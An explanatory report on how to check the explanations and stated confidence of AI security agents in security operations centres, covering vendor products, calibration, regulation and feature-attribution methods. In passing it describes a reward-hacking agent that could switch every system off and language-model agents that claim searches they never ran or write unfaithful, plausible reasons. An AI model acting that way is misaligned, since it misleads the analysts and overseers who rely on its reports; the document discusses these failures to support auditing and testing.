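# How to check the explanations and stated confidence of AI security agents

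## What do AI security agents do, and what do they report about their own decisions?

A security agent is an AI system that gathers evidence and decides or acts in defence of a computer network. Such agents work mainly in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. They sort alerts, investigate some of them and, where the organisation allows it, close them or respond without waiting for a person. Many also give reasons for each verdict and state their confidence as a number or label. An analyst who reopens a closed case uses both to judge whether the agent was right, and an organisation can use the stated confidence to decide whether an analyst sees the case.

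### One alert, from rule to closure

An alert starts with a detection rule, a pattern that software looks for in the logs of computers, accounts and network devices. When the software finds the pattern, it adds an alert to the SOC's queue. A security information and event management system (SIEM) stores the logs in one place, where analysts can search them.

Exaforce, a company that sells security agents, gives an example in the Help Net Security opinion piece *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*. Its system traced suspicious activity on a customer's Amazon cloud account, which belonged to a machine rather than a person, to a residential internet address. The address turned out to belong to a workspace that employees shared, and the activity was harmless.

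Most alerts come from legitimate activity. Security teams tune many rules for broad coverage, so a rule fires on a suspicious pattern whatever its cause. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls such an alert a benign trigger: the rule matched correctly, but the activity was legitimate, which only local context can show. The paper's test uses four days of recorded network activity that included a staged attack. In the sample, one rule about the start of encrypted connections produced 276 alerts, three from the attack and 273 from routine traffic, and nothing in the rule itself separates the two groups. Attacks made up 18% of the whole sample (225 of 1,247 alerts). The base rate, meaning the share of all alerts that come from real attacks, is far lower in a working SOC, where analysts may process tens of thousands of alerts a day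 and confirm only a negligible fraction as compromises.

Alert triage is the first pass through this queue. It either dismisses an alert, which closes it, or escalates it to a human analyst for deeper investigation. A wrong escalation wastes the analyst's time. An average investigation takes about 75 minutes, according to a survey commissioned by the vendor Prophet Security and summarised in IT-Online's *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026). A wrong dismissal can be far more harmful, because it may end all review of the alert and let the attacker continue unobserved, with no known limit to the damage.

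Escalating every alert would not solve the problem, though. In a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, wrongly escalating one alert in a hundred would take up 125 hours of analyst time daily at the survey's rate, and tired analysts miss attacks too. Many SOCs already leave some alerts uninvestigated. Prophet's 250 respondents put the share at 28% on average, while a survey by another vendor, Dropzone AI, reported in ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, put it at 55%. Both companies sell products meant to reduce that share, and their figures are too far apart to establish its true size. Still, both figures suggest that without an agent's verdict, an alert would often get no investigation rather than a careful human one.

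### Three kinds of system

Classifiers are the oldest of the systems that people now call AI defence. A classifier takes measurements of a file, a network connection or a run of log entries and returns a score for how suspicious they look. Later designs relate events to one another or trace chains of cause and effect between processes, but Tsegai and colleagues point out that the designers of all these systems fix the procedure in advance, and the system never decides to look for more evidence. Because it conducts no investigation that it could describe, it can report only the score and, with extra software, a feature attribution, which assigns a share of the score to each input feature, such as an unfamiliar address or the hour of the night. A score of 0.9 means a 90% probability of an attack only if someone has checked the scores against outcomes.

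Defence agents trained by reinforcement learning choose actions as well as produce scores. In reinforcement learning, a program rates each action with a number, the reward, and adjusts the agent over many trials so that it collects more reward. Researchers run these trials on practice networks to avoid running them on live ones. *Towards the Deployment of Realistic Autonomous Cyber Network Defence* (Vyas, Mavroudis and Burnap, 2025) distinguishes simulated networks, which exist only as code that moves between a finite set of states, from emulated networks, which researchers build from virtual machines.

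*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) is a joint study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and CETaS at the Alan Turing Institute in the United Kingdom. The researchers interviewed 23 experts and examined the code of several training environments. They found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use and expected none for years. The networks in the training environments were tiny. In CAGE 2, a public competition, the agent defended thirteen computers and received 62 observations about them. It had 158 possible actions, such as cleaning a machine or setting up a decoy, compared with up to 361 moves in the board game Go. Real defenders have a practically unlimited number of choices, and the information they need may be hidden, or an attacker may have falsified it.

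The winning CAGE 2 entry shows how little an agent of this kind can report. Its decision network took in the 62 observations and produced 36 numbers, one for each action it considered, adding up to one. Each number is a preference for an action, shaped by training to earn reward. Someone who sees 0.9 beside "clean computer 7" may misread it as 90% certainty that computer 7 is infected. A reader would also want reasons, because rewards can encourage bad actions. Lohn and colleagues note that an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off every system could meet it by switching every system off.

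Their interviewees asked for more. CSET's summary lists six requirements for a trustworthy system. One of them, auditability, requires logs that preserve both the agent's decisions and its rationale, even when the agent works faster than people can follow. Decisions are easy to log, but a rationale is harder to record when the decision came from a few thousand numerical weights. In 2025, Vyas and colleagues still listed explainability as a gap between research and deployment.

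Language-model agents reached the market first, and they work differently. The agent starts with the alert, writes a search, reads what the SIEM returns, chooses the next search and then writes a verdict. For the machine account in Amazon's cloud, it might look up who owns the internet address, then check whether other accounts use the same one. Tsegai and colleagues chose language models because an analyst can read their stated reasons and overrule them.

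These agents can report more about themselves than the older systems can, in several forms:

- written reasons, composed for the analyst alongside the verdict;
- a chain of thought, the text that the model writes while working towards an answer;
- an investigation record, the log of the agent's queries, the results returned and the decisions taken;
- stated confidence, the probability of being right that the agent gives in words or numbers.

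The record of searches differs from the rest because ordinary software, rather than the model, can write it as each search runs. If a model claims it checked the address but never did, the record will contain no such search. Stated confidence also needs caution, because a language model can write "95% confident" whether or not anyone has counted how often it was right before.

Fluent reasons also don't prove that an agent is competent. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) compares a language-model agent with fixed rules in a small demonstration. The agent caught every attack and the rules caught three quarters, but the test had only six alerts, so the difference was one attack. Tsegai and colleagues tested six agent designs on 1,247 alerts. Five common designs dismissed between 40% and 70% of the real attacks, while the sixth, which was the researchers' own, dismissed 3%.

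### What the terms mean

The table applies six terms to the machine-account alert. The examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Any account of why a system reached a decision: feature scores, written reasons or cited evidence | "Closed: the address belongs to a shared employee workspace." |
| Faithfulness | How far an explanation matches what actually produced the decision | The agent cites the workspace but would have closed the alert whoever owned the address. The explanation is unfaithful. |
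| Plausibility | How convincing an explanation is to a reader, faithful or not | The analyst accepts the workspace story because staff often work from there. |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and the share of cases that turn out right | Of 100 alerts that the agent closes at 90% confidence, 90 prove harmless. |
| Discrimination | How well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level | The agent's wrong dismissals carry lower confidence than its right ones. |
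| Abstention | Declining to decide and handing the case to a person | The agent cannot find the owner of the address and passes the alert on without a verdict. |

A faithful explanation can be implausible. For example, an agent might close the alert because the account's name resembles one in an old list of approved accounts. If the agent reports that reason, its explanation is faithful, but any analyst would reject it. A plausible but false explanation is more dangerous because it gives the analyst no reason to look further.

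Calibration also differs from discrimination, and the difference matters when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent closes 1,000 alerts as benign, ten of which are attacks, and states 99% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, because 990 of its verdicts are right, but its confidence doesn't help an analyst with time to recheck fifty cases decide which ones to choose. A second agent closes the same alerts with 70% confidence for the ten attacks and 90% for the rest. It is badly calibrated, but an analyst who starts with its least confident verdicts finds all ten attacks in the first ten cases.

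### How widely organisations use them

Surveys from late 2026 give very different adoption figures. The vendor Strike48 polled 534 security and IT leaders and found that 74% had deployed agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*. The May figure comes from Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), a poll of only 100 leaders, so the apparent doubling compares two different groups. Infosecurity Magazine's *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* reported an October survey by Flashpoint, a threat-intelligence vendor, which found that 25% of respondents were using agentic AI in active defence and another 20% were running closed pilots.

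Sources with less commercial interest in agents give more cautious accounts. A World Economic Forum paper described security teams as only starting to test agentic systems, according to Help Net Security's May article *Security teams are turning to AI to survive alert overload* (2026). A year earlier, the research firm Gartner had estimated adoption at below 10%. It now expects 70% of large SOCs to pilot agents by 2028 but only 15% to gain measurably without structured evaluation, according to Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026). Agents are clearly in use outside the laboratory, but the share of SOCs that depend on them is unknown.

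Security teams have been slower to give agents autonomy than to deploy them. Even in Strike48's later survey, only 30% of teams gave agents high or full autonomy, while 47% had people either carry out each action or approve it in advance. Managed services, where a vendor runs the defence for its customers, may give agents more autonomy. Aaron Bugal of Sophos, speaking about his own company's product, claimed to PCQuest that autonomous functions review and close more than half of the service's cases, with further analysis when confidence at an early stage is too low.

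### What three products show their users

CrowdStrike put its Charlotte AI Detection Triage agent on general sale in February 2025 (CrowdStrike, 2025). For each detection, the agent gives a verdict, a confidence score, a recommendation and an explanation. CrowdStrike advertises more than 98% accuracy, measured against the decisions of its own analysts, so any errors that the agent and the analysts share count as correct. The figure also doesn't show the miss rate, which is the share of real attacks that the agent dismisses. If one alert in a hundred were an attack, an agent that dismissed every alert would be 99% accurate.

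Microsoft made an Alert Triage Agent generally available in November 2026 as part of a new platform, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*. In earlier documentation for the Security Alert Triage Agent in Microsoft Defender, Microsoft says the agent resolves alerts that it judges false and leaves the others open for an analyst. For each alert, Microsoft promises a verdict, the key evidence, reasons in plain language and a diagram of the agent's workflow, backed by an audit log. It lists no confidence figure. The diagram may also show little of what the agent did. In a FAQ from the preview period, Microsoft explained that each node shows a step's name, status, duration and timestamp, without an in-depth summary of the agent's actions, so users had to infer the step's purpose from its title.

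Of the three agents, Google's Triage and Investigation Agent reports the most about its decisions, according to its documentation. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reported it as generally available in 2026. An investigation takes about a minute on average. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes a verdict of true or false positive, a confidence level, a summary of how the agent reached its conclusion and a timeline of the intermediate steps. The timeline can be short, because the agent stops before gathering wider evidence if it initially classes an alert as low risk.

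In this product the confidence level can also trigger actions. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* includes a sample playbook, a set of automatic steps that a customer can adapt. When the agent calls an alert a false positive with high confidence, the playbook closes it. If the confidence is low or medium, the playbook sends the alert to an analyst, which amounts to abstention. For a true positive, the playbook takes steps such as isolating a computer or blocking a user, whatever the confidence level. Google doesn't state in either guide how the agent arrives at "high", or how many high-confidence dismissals later prove to be attacks.

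## What must an agent report, and which rules require it?

The people who rely on an agent need different information at different times, and no single report serves them all. A buyer deciding whether to switch on Google's sample playbook needs to know how often the agent's high-confidence dismissals are correct, but an analyst handling a single alert may not. Google's guides do not include this figure.

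### Who needs the report, and when

In an invented case, an agent receives an alert at two in the morning that an unfamiliar program on an accountant's laptop is sending data to an address abroad. The agent searches the logs, concludes that the program is malicious and isolates the laptop, cutting every network connection except the one to the security team's tools. This may have stopped a theft, but if the program was a new backup tool, the agent was wrong and the accountant can't run the payroll in the morning.

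| Reader | What the agent or its vendor must report | What makes the report testable |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst, during the incident | The evidence for the verdict, searches that found nothing, other causes considered, confidence, and how to reverse the isolation | Each claim links to a log entry that the analyst can open |
| Engineer, after an error | The full investigation record, with the versions of the model, instructions and settings in use | The engineer can rerun the case with one piece of evidence changed |
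| Buyer, before purchase | The miss rate, the rate of wrong isolations, how often verdicts at each confidence level proved right, and the conditions that the vendor tested | The buyer can repeat the measurement on its own alerts |
| Regulator, at audit | Every action, including those that nobody disputed, who could have overruled it, and what has changed in the system since approval | Software outside the agent's control writes the log, and the regulator picks the cases |

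An agent's report should include searches that found nothing, which are easy to leave out, and show whether each source was working and covered the period in question. Without that information, an empty search can mislead. If the agent found no approved request to install the program, that counts against the program only if the company records such requests. A search for earlier connections to the foreign address will also come back empty if the laptop stopped sending logs last week.

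An analyst can use the agent's list of rejected causes to decide what to check. If the agent ruled out backup software because the program had no valid signature from a known publisher, the analyst can inspect the signature. If the agent never considered backup software, the analyst can start there. But a language model can make up such a list after reaching its conclusion, so an engineer should compare the list with the searches that the agent ran.

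No one can score an agent's confidence unless it refers to a specific claim. "90% confident" might mean that the program is malicious, that an attacker controls the laptop, or that isolating the laptop is the right response. The program could be malicious but harmless because the firewall had already blocked its traffic, in which case isolating the laptop achieved nothing. If the agent reports one number without naming the claim, it can look right afterwards as long as any one of these claims is true.

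The agent should also report when a case lies outside its competence. For example, the vendor may have tested it only on office laptops running Windows, while the laptop under investigation runs Linux and records different events. The analyst needs to know about this limit when handling the case, as does the buyer before signing a contract.

A buyer needs to know how many attacks the agent dismissed, and explanations of single decisions can't show that, however well argued they are. Someone has to establish what really happened in a sample of cases, including closed ones, and designing that test is a separate subject.

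### NIST's four principles

A report by NIST (2021), the US government's standards institute, proposes four principles for explainable AI: Explanation, Meaningful, Explanation Accuracy and Knowledge Limits. They cover much of what the analyst and the engineer need.

Under the explanation principle, an agent should give evidence or reasons for an outcome or process. The report "Isolated because an unknown program sent data abroad" would satisfy it. A false reason would also satisfy it, because the principle alone sets no standard for the quality of the explanation.

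An explanation is meaningful if its recipient can understand it. The analyst can use the program's name, its digital fingerprint and the time of each connection. The accountant needs to know that the security team has disconnected the laptop, why, and whom to call. One explanation will rarely serve both, so the agent needs to write at least two versions.

Explanation accuracy is close to faithfulness and requires that an explanation correctly reflect how the system produced its output. If the agent isolates any laptop that sends data abroad after midnight, whatever program is running, then an explanation that gives the unknown program as the reason fails this principle, even if the program turns out to be malware and isolating the laptop was the right decision. The principle can also conflict with meaningfulness, because an explanation short enough for the accountant leaves out most of what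 happened.

Under the knowledge-limits principle, a system operates only in the conditions it was designed for and only when it has enough confidence in its output. The Linux laptop would fall outside those conditions, and conflicting evidence on an ordinary Windows laptop could leave the agent without enough confidence. In either case, the agent should abstain.

NIST sets no figure for sufficient confidence, and no single figure would work because the right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that a laptop is compromised, F the cost of isolating a healthy laptop, and M the cost of leaving a compromised one connected. Isolation has the lower expected cost when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as p being greater than F/(F + M). If F is $500 for a lost morning and M is $20,000 for a theft, the threshold is about 2.4%. For a server whose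 shutdown costs $60,000 and whose compromise would cost $140,000, it is 30%. (All four costs are invented.) An agent that always waited for "high confidence" would therefore leave many compromised laptops connected. The calculation also assumes that the agent's stated probabilities are calibrated. A stated 30% is useless here if only 5% of past cases given that rating were real compromises.

NIST's report creates no legal duty and sets no pass mark. A buyer can use its principles as a list of questions but would have to devise a test for each.

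### IEEE 7001's graded levels

IEEE, the international engineering association, went further towards measurement with a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems (IEEE, 2021). The standard covers non-physical systems as well as vehicles and robots, so it can apply to an agent that exists only as software. Its general principle is that people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved as it did.

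The standard distinguishes five groups of people: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, incident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group it sets five levels of transparency, from minimally acceptable to stringent, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. Designers can choose a target level for each group before they build a system, and an assessor can later check whether the system meets it.

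For users, the levels ask for different kinds of help. Applied to the agent that isolated the laptop, they would look like this:

1. The analyst has a manual that explains, with examples, when the agent isolates machines.
2. The analyst can rehearse isolations in interactive training.
3. The analyst can ask why the agent has just isolated this laptop and get a brief answer at once.
4. The analyst can ask what the agent would do in another situation, such as the same alert on the payroll server.
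5. The agent explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to what the analyst needs.

An assessor can quickly check whether these functions exist, but their existence is little evidence that the answers are true, because a language model will produce a fluent reply at level 3 or 4 whether or not it is accurate. Level 4 allows a stronger test, because an engineer can compare the agent's predictions with its behaviour. If the agent predicts that it would leave the payroll server connected and call an analyst, the engineer can stage that alert on a test server and see whether it does.

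For SOCs that run several agents, it matters that the standard covers how subsystems interact within one autonomous system but not how one system makes itself transparent to another. A triage agent and a response agent sold as one product would probably count as subsystems. If the two came from different vendors and the first told the second to isolate the laptop, their exchange would probably fall outside the standard, though each agent's account to the analyst would still be covered.

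IEEE 7001 is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it. A contract could require a specific level, such as level 4 for analysts, but the buyer would need to add separate terms on faithfulness and calibration.

### Articles 12 to 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, a European Union (2024) regulation, makes some of these requirements law, but its detailed duties apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Articles 12 to 15 contain the duties most closely related to what an agent reports about itself.

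Article 12, on record-keeping, requires that a high-risk system be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents for some biometric identification systems. For other systems, it gives the purposes of logging but doesn't specify what the logs must contain. A vendor might therefore argue that "laptop isolated, 02:14" is an adequate entry, even though an engineer could not reconstruct the error from it.

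Article 13 requires providers, the companies that supply a system, to make its operation transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output. They must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. They must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider whose agent offers no explanations may have little to report on this point.

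Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse its decisions, and stop it. When designing the system, providers must also account for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A button that reconnects the isolated laptop would meet part of the oversight duty, but the analyst also needs enough information to judge whether to press it.

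Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions. Systems must also withstand manipulation, including through corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause errors. Security agents constantly face such inputs because attackers write some of the data the agents read.

These duties are binding but set no numerical threshold. The provider decides much of what "accuracy" means, and the figure it reports need not reveal the miss rate. None of the four articles explicitly requires a provider to measure calibration or show that explanations are faithful. A buyer who receives only the required instructions could be unable to tell how many attacks the agent dismissed with high confidence.

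The duties have also been postponed by the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law.

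### Are security agents high-risk under the Act?

Many AI security agents are probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. A system can be high-risk if its use is on the Act's list, which includes safety components in the operation of critical infrastructure such as water, electricity and critical digital infrastructure. But Recital 55, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, says that components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes should not qualify as safety components", as quoted by Mishcon de Reya. This suggests that even a power company's security agent may not qualify.

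The European Commission's draft guidelines follow the recital. They list six kinds of safety function for critical infrastructure, including detecting situations that may lead directly to physical harm and controlling another system that performs a safety function. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that systems used solely for cybersecurity fall outside this category. An agent that guards a water company's office laptops would therefore not be subject to Articles 12 to 15 through this category, even though an attack it missed might spread to the pumps.

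The exclusion is less secure than it looks, because recitals do not bind on their own. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that courts and authorities read the articles in light of the recitals. The binding definition is in Article 3(14) of the amended text published by the European Union. A component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them.

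A recital of the Omnibus narrows the purpose test by leaving it to the provider to determine the system's intended purpose. A vendor who sells an agent only to protect data and networks therefore has a good argument that the agent has no safety function. The failure test is harder to avoid. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that decides where to spray chemicals on farmland. Its provider may intend only to save chemicals, but the system can still be a safety component because it endangers people nearby if it fails to account for them.

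A security agent with the power to isolate machines could be in a similar position. Suppose an engineer is using the laptop to control pressure in a water main, and the agent wrongly isolates it. The vendor intended the agent only for cybersecurity, but the mistake may endanger people. Recital 55 supports an exemption, while the failure test in Article 3(14) supports applying the high-risk rules. An article outranks a recital, but until a court or final guidance settles the point, a vendor whose agent can disconnect industrial equipment shouldn't assume that it is exempt.

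AI also counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a product's safety component, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) attribute this rule to the harm that AI can do to health and safety when it operates as a safety component. Recital 55 concerns critical infrastructure, so it doesn't settle how product law treats cybersecurity. According to Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission*, the Commission earlier read the Act together with the EU's 2014 law on radio equipment and concluded that AI cybersecurity components in wireless devices were high-risk. That could include an agent built into a router. The Commission reached this conclusion before the Omnibus, whose definition of a safety function refers only to people and property.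 The new wording appears to weaken the conclusion.

The Act's list also includes uses unrelated to safety components, such as AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour. A vendor that sells an agent to score employees as possible insider threats could therefore face high-risk duties, regardless of Recital 55.

### US military rules on autonomy

People sometimes cite the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), as a model for autonomous cyber defence. It requires the technologies and data sources in such weapons to be auditable, explainable and transparent to the relevant personnel. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended must abstain, either by stopping or by asking an operator for further input.

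None of this applies to a security agent, because the directive's opening section excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported the exclusion when the department published the text. Even if the directive did apply, it would give buyers no pass mark. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected against realistic adversaries, but the directive's policy section attaches no number to that phrase.

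The exclusion may not last. The January 2023 version of the directive was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no updated version has surfaced publicly, though one may exist. The exclusion therefore stands in the latest version known to the public. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the new version should treat the software that chooses targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would extend the directive to more software without necessarily covering network defence.

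Military cyber tools have their own testing rule. *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), an instruction from the newly renamed Department of War, took effect on 15 July and binds the department's branches. It requires tests before operational use that give commanders "a consistent measurable degree of confidence" in a capability. Commanders can waive some of the test considerations in an emergency, but not all. The instruction covers cyber weapons and the tools that support them, but it is unclear whether it covers an agent that only triages alerts on the department's own network. It also refers to the commander's confidence in the tool, not the confidence that an agent attaches to a verdict.

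A binding instruction matters because military teams don't always follow softer guidance closely. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten Pentagon AI projects, including weapons and surveillance tools. The GAO's Alissa Czyz told KJZZ that the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, which include real-time monitoring, are in a memo rather than an instruction (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements weren't aligned with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common such gaps are, and some of the ten were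 at an early stage.

### Guidance from the Five Eyes agencies

Cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published the joint guidance *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agentic AI systems. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) says it is addressed to organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents. That includes vendors of security agents and the SOCs that use them.

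The guidance doesn't bind anyone by itself. The agencies regard methods for evaluating agents as immature, so their guidance is unlikely to set a pass mark. In a passage quoted by AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*, they advise organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until evaluation methods and standards improve.

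In the laptop case, this advice favours actions that people can undo. Isolating the laptop is fairly easy to reverse if the analyst learns of it promptly, but wiping it is not. An organisation following the advice might therefore let the agent isolate machines at night but require a person to approve a wipe. An analyst can reopen a closed alert but may never look at it again, so a SOC that wants dismissals to be reversible in practice has to schedule rechecks.

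### Government purchasing rules

Governments can also set requirements through what they buy. NSPM-11 covers AI for the US military and intelligence agencies. It requires the systems they rely on to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and calls for security and reliability tests, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. It also calls for contract clauses that prevent companies from disabling or materially changing systems the government depends on. The memorandum binds agencies directly and would apply to vendors through their contracts. Agencies would need to define how to measure each of the four qualities before a vendor could pass or fail.

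Civilian agencies have separate rules. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued M-25-22, a memorandum on buying AI that does not cover national security systems. It directs agencies to address performance, testing and monitoring in their purchases, so it too affects vendors mainly through contracts. It sets no general threshold for calibration, faithful explanations or missed attacks, so officials buying a security agent would have to set their own, after checking whether newer instructions have changed the memorandum's terms.

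A Pentagon instruction on AI tools that help write code shows how specific a purchasing condition can be. It took effect on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that approved services must let designated authorities audit and monitor their use, and that software teams must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets behind the code. An inspector can check whether that record exists and matches what ran.

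The instruction doesn't cover security agents, but a buyer could put both conditions into a contract for such an agent. The version record would be especially useful because a vendor can replace the model behind an agent without changing the product's name. The miss rate and calibration the buyer measured before purchase would then describe a system no longer in use. The contract could also require the vendor to announce such changes in advance and repeat the agreed tests before the new version may isolate a laptop or close an alert on its own.

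## Do explanations of detectors and trained defence agents describe how they decide?

None of the rules on what agents must report includes a test of faithfulness, so a buyer who wants to rely on an explanation needs to know how the vendor's software produces it. Classifiers and defence agents trained by reinforcement learning give no reasons of their own. When an analyst sees "failed logins: +0.45" beside an alert, the figure comes from a separate program, the explainer, which usually runs the model on altered copies of the alert and summarises how the score changes. The summary can be wrong even when the verdict is right. (The written reasons of language-model agents can fail in other ways.)

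### How an explainer produces feature scores

A hypothetical detector looks for stolen passwords using two features of each sign-in: many failed logins on the account in the past hour, and a country new to the account. Its score is 0.10 with neither feature, 0.40 with failed logins only, 0.30 with a new country only, and 0.90 with both. An alert has both features, and the analyst wants to know how much each contributed to the rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

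On their own, failed logins raise the score by 0.30 and a new country raises it by 0.20. When both are present, the score rises by a further 0.30, which the explainer has to divide between them. The Shapley value, which game theorists devised to share a team's winnings among its members, divides it by adding the features in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the score.

| Order | Failed logins add | New country adds |
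|---|---|---|
| Failed logins first | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
| New country first | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The two shares add up to the full rise of 0.80. Without the failed logins, the score would fall by 0.60, from 0.90 to 0.30. This is more than their share of 0.45, so a share shouldn't be read as the amount the score would fall without that input.

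SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies this method to machine-learning models. A detector with 40 features has more than a trillion combinations of present and absent features, so SHAP either tries a sample of them or, like the TreeSHAP version, uses a shortcut based on the structure of a particular type of model. Most models also can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from background records, such as ordinary past sign-ins. Its scores depend on which records the engineer supplies.

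LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces the detector with a simpler formula that behaves similarly near one alert:

1. LIME makes many copies of the alert and changes their feature values at random.
2. It runs the detector on each copy and records the score.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original alert.
4. It fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the features, to the recorded scores.
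5. It reports the weights in that formula as the explanation.

Suppose LIME gives no weight to the sign-in with neither feature because it resembles the alert least. The formula −0.20 + 0.60 for failed logins + 0.50 for a new country fits the other three cases exactly, so LIME would report 0.60 and 0.50, where SHAP reported 0.45 and 0.35. But the formula gives a sign-in with neither feature a score of −0.20, while the detector gives it 0.10. Because the copies are random, a second run of LIME can also give different scores.

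Gradient methods work on neural networks and other models whose scores change smoothly. A gradient measures how fast the score changes when a feature changes slightly. A gradient calculated at the alert can miss an important feature. If a detector's score stops rising after ten failed logins, the gradient for an alert with forty is zero, even though the failed logins caused the alert.

Integrated gradients avoids this problem by starting from a baseline record, such as a sign-in with no suspicious features, and moving in a straight line to the alert. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the result by the feature's total change:

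score of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

Here x is the alert, b is the baseline, F is the detector's score and t is the fraction of the path covered. Suppose the detector computes 0.10 + 0.30a + 0.20c + 0.30ac, where a stands for failed logins, c stands for a new country, and both run from 0 to 1. This matches all four scores in the example. Along the path, the gradient for failed logins is 0.30 + 0.30t, which averages 0.45. The gradient for a new country is 0.20 + 0.30t, which averages 0.35. These averages equal the Shapley shares, although the two methods can disagree on other detectors.

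DeepLIFT also compares the alert with a baseline, called the reference. It runs the network once on each and measures how much the output of every internal unit differs. It then works backwards through the layers to divide the difference in the final score among the input features. The shares add up to that difference, as they do with integrated gradients, but DeepLIFT doesn't follow a path between the baseline and the alert.

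Because these methods compare the alert with a baseline, changing the baseline can change the explanation. Suppose the account belongs to a server that strangers try to break into all day. An engineer might choose a baseline with many failed logins and the usual country. The score then starts at 0.40 rather than 0.10, the new country receives the entire rise of 0.50, and the failed logins receive nothing. Both explanations are correct, but one compares the alert with a quiet account and the other with this server's normal day. An analyst who sees the scores without the baseline can't tell which comparison the explainer made.

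### Tests for explanations

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues proposed six criteria in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2020) and applied them to models that look for Android malware and vulnerable code. Arreche and Abdallah adapted these criteria for network intrusion detection in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025).

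| Criterion | What the test asks |
|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy | Does the detector get worse when engineers remove the features that the explainer ranked highest? |
| Sparsity | Do a few features receive most of the credit? |
| Completeness | Does the method give a valid explanation for every record, including unusual ones? |
| Stability | Do repeated runs on the same record give the same top features? |
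| Efficiency | How long does an explanation take? |
| Robustness | Does the explanation hold up when faults or an attacker disturb the input? |

Descriptive accuracy comes closest to testing faithfulness. An explainer can be sparse, stable and fast but reveal nothing about the detector, for example if it names the same two features for every alert. Robustness matters because security tools face attackers. Tolay (2026) points out in *Beyond Detection Accuracy* that people can manipulate explanations to mislead.

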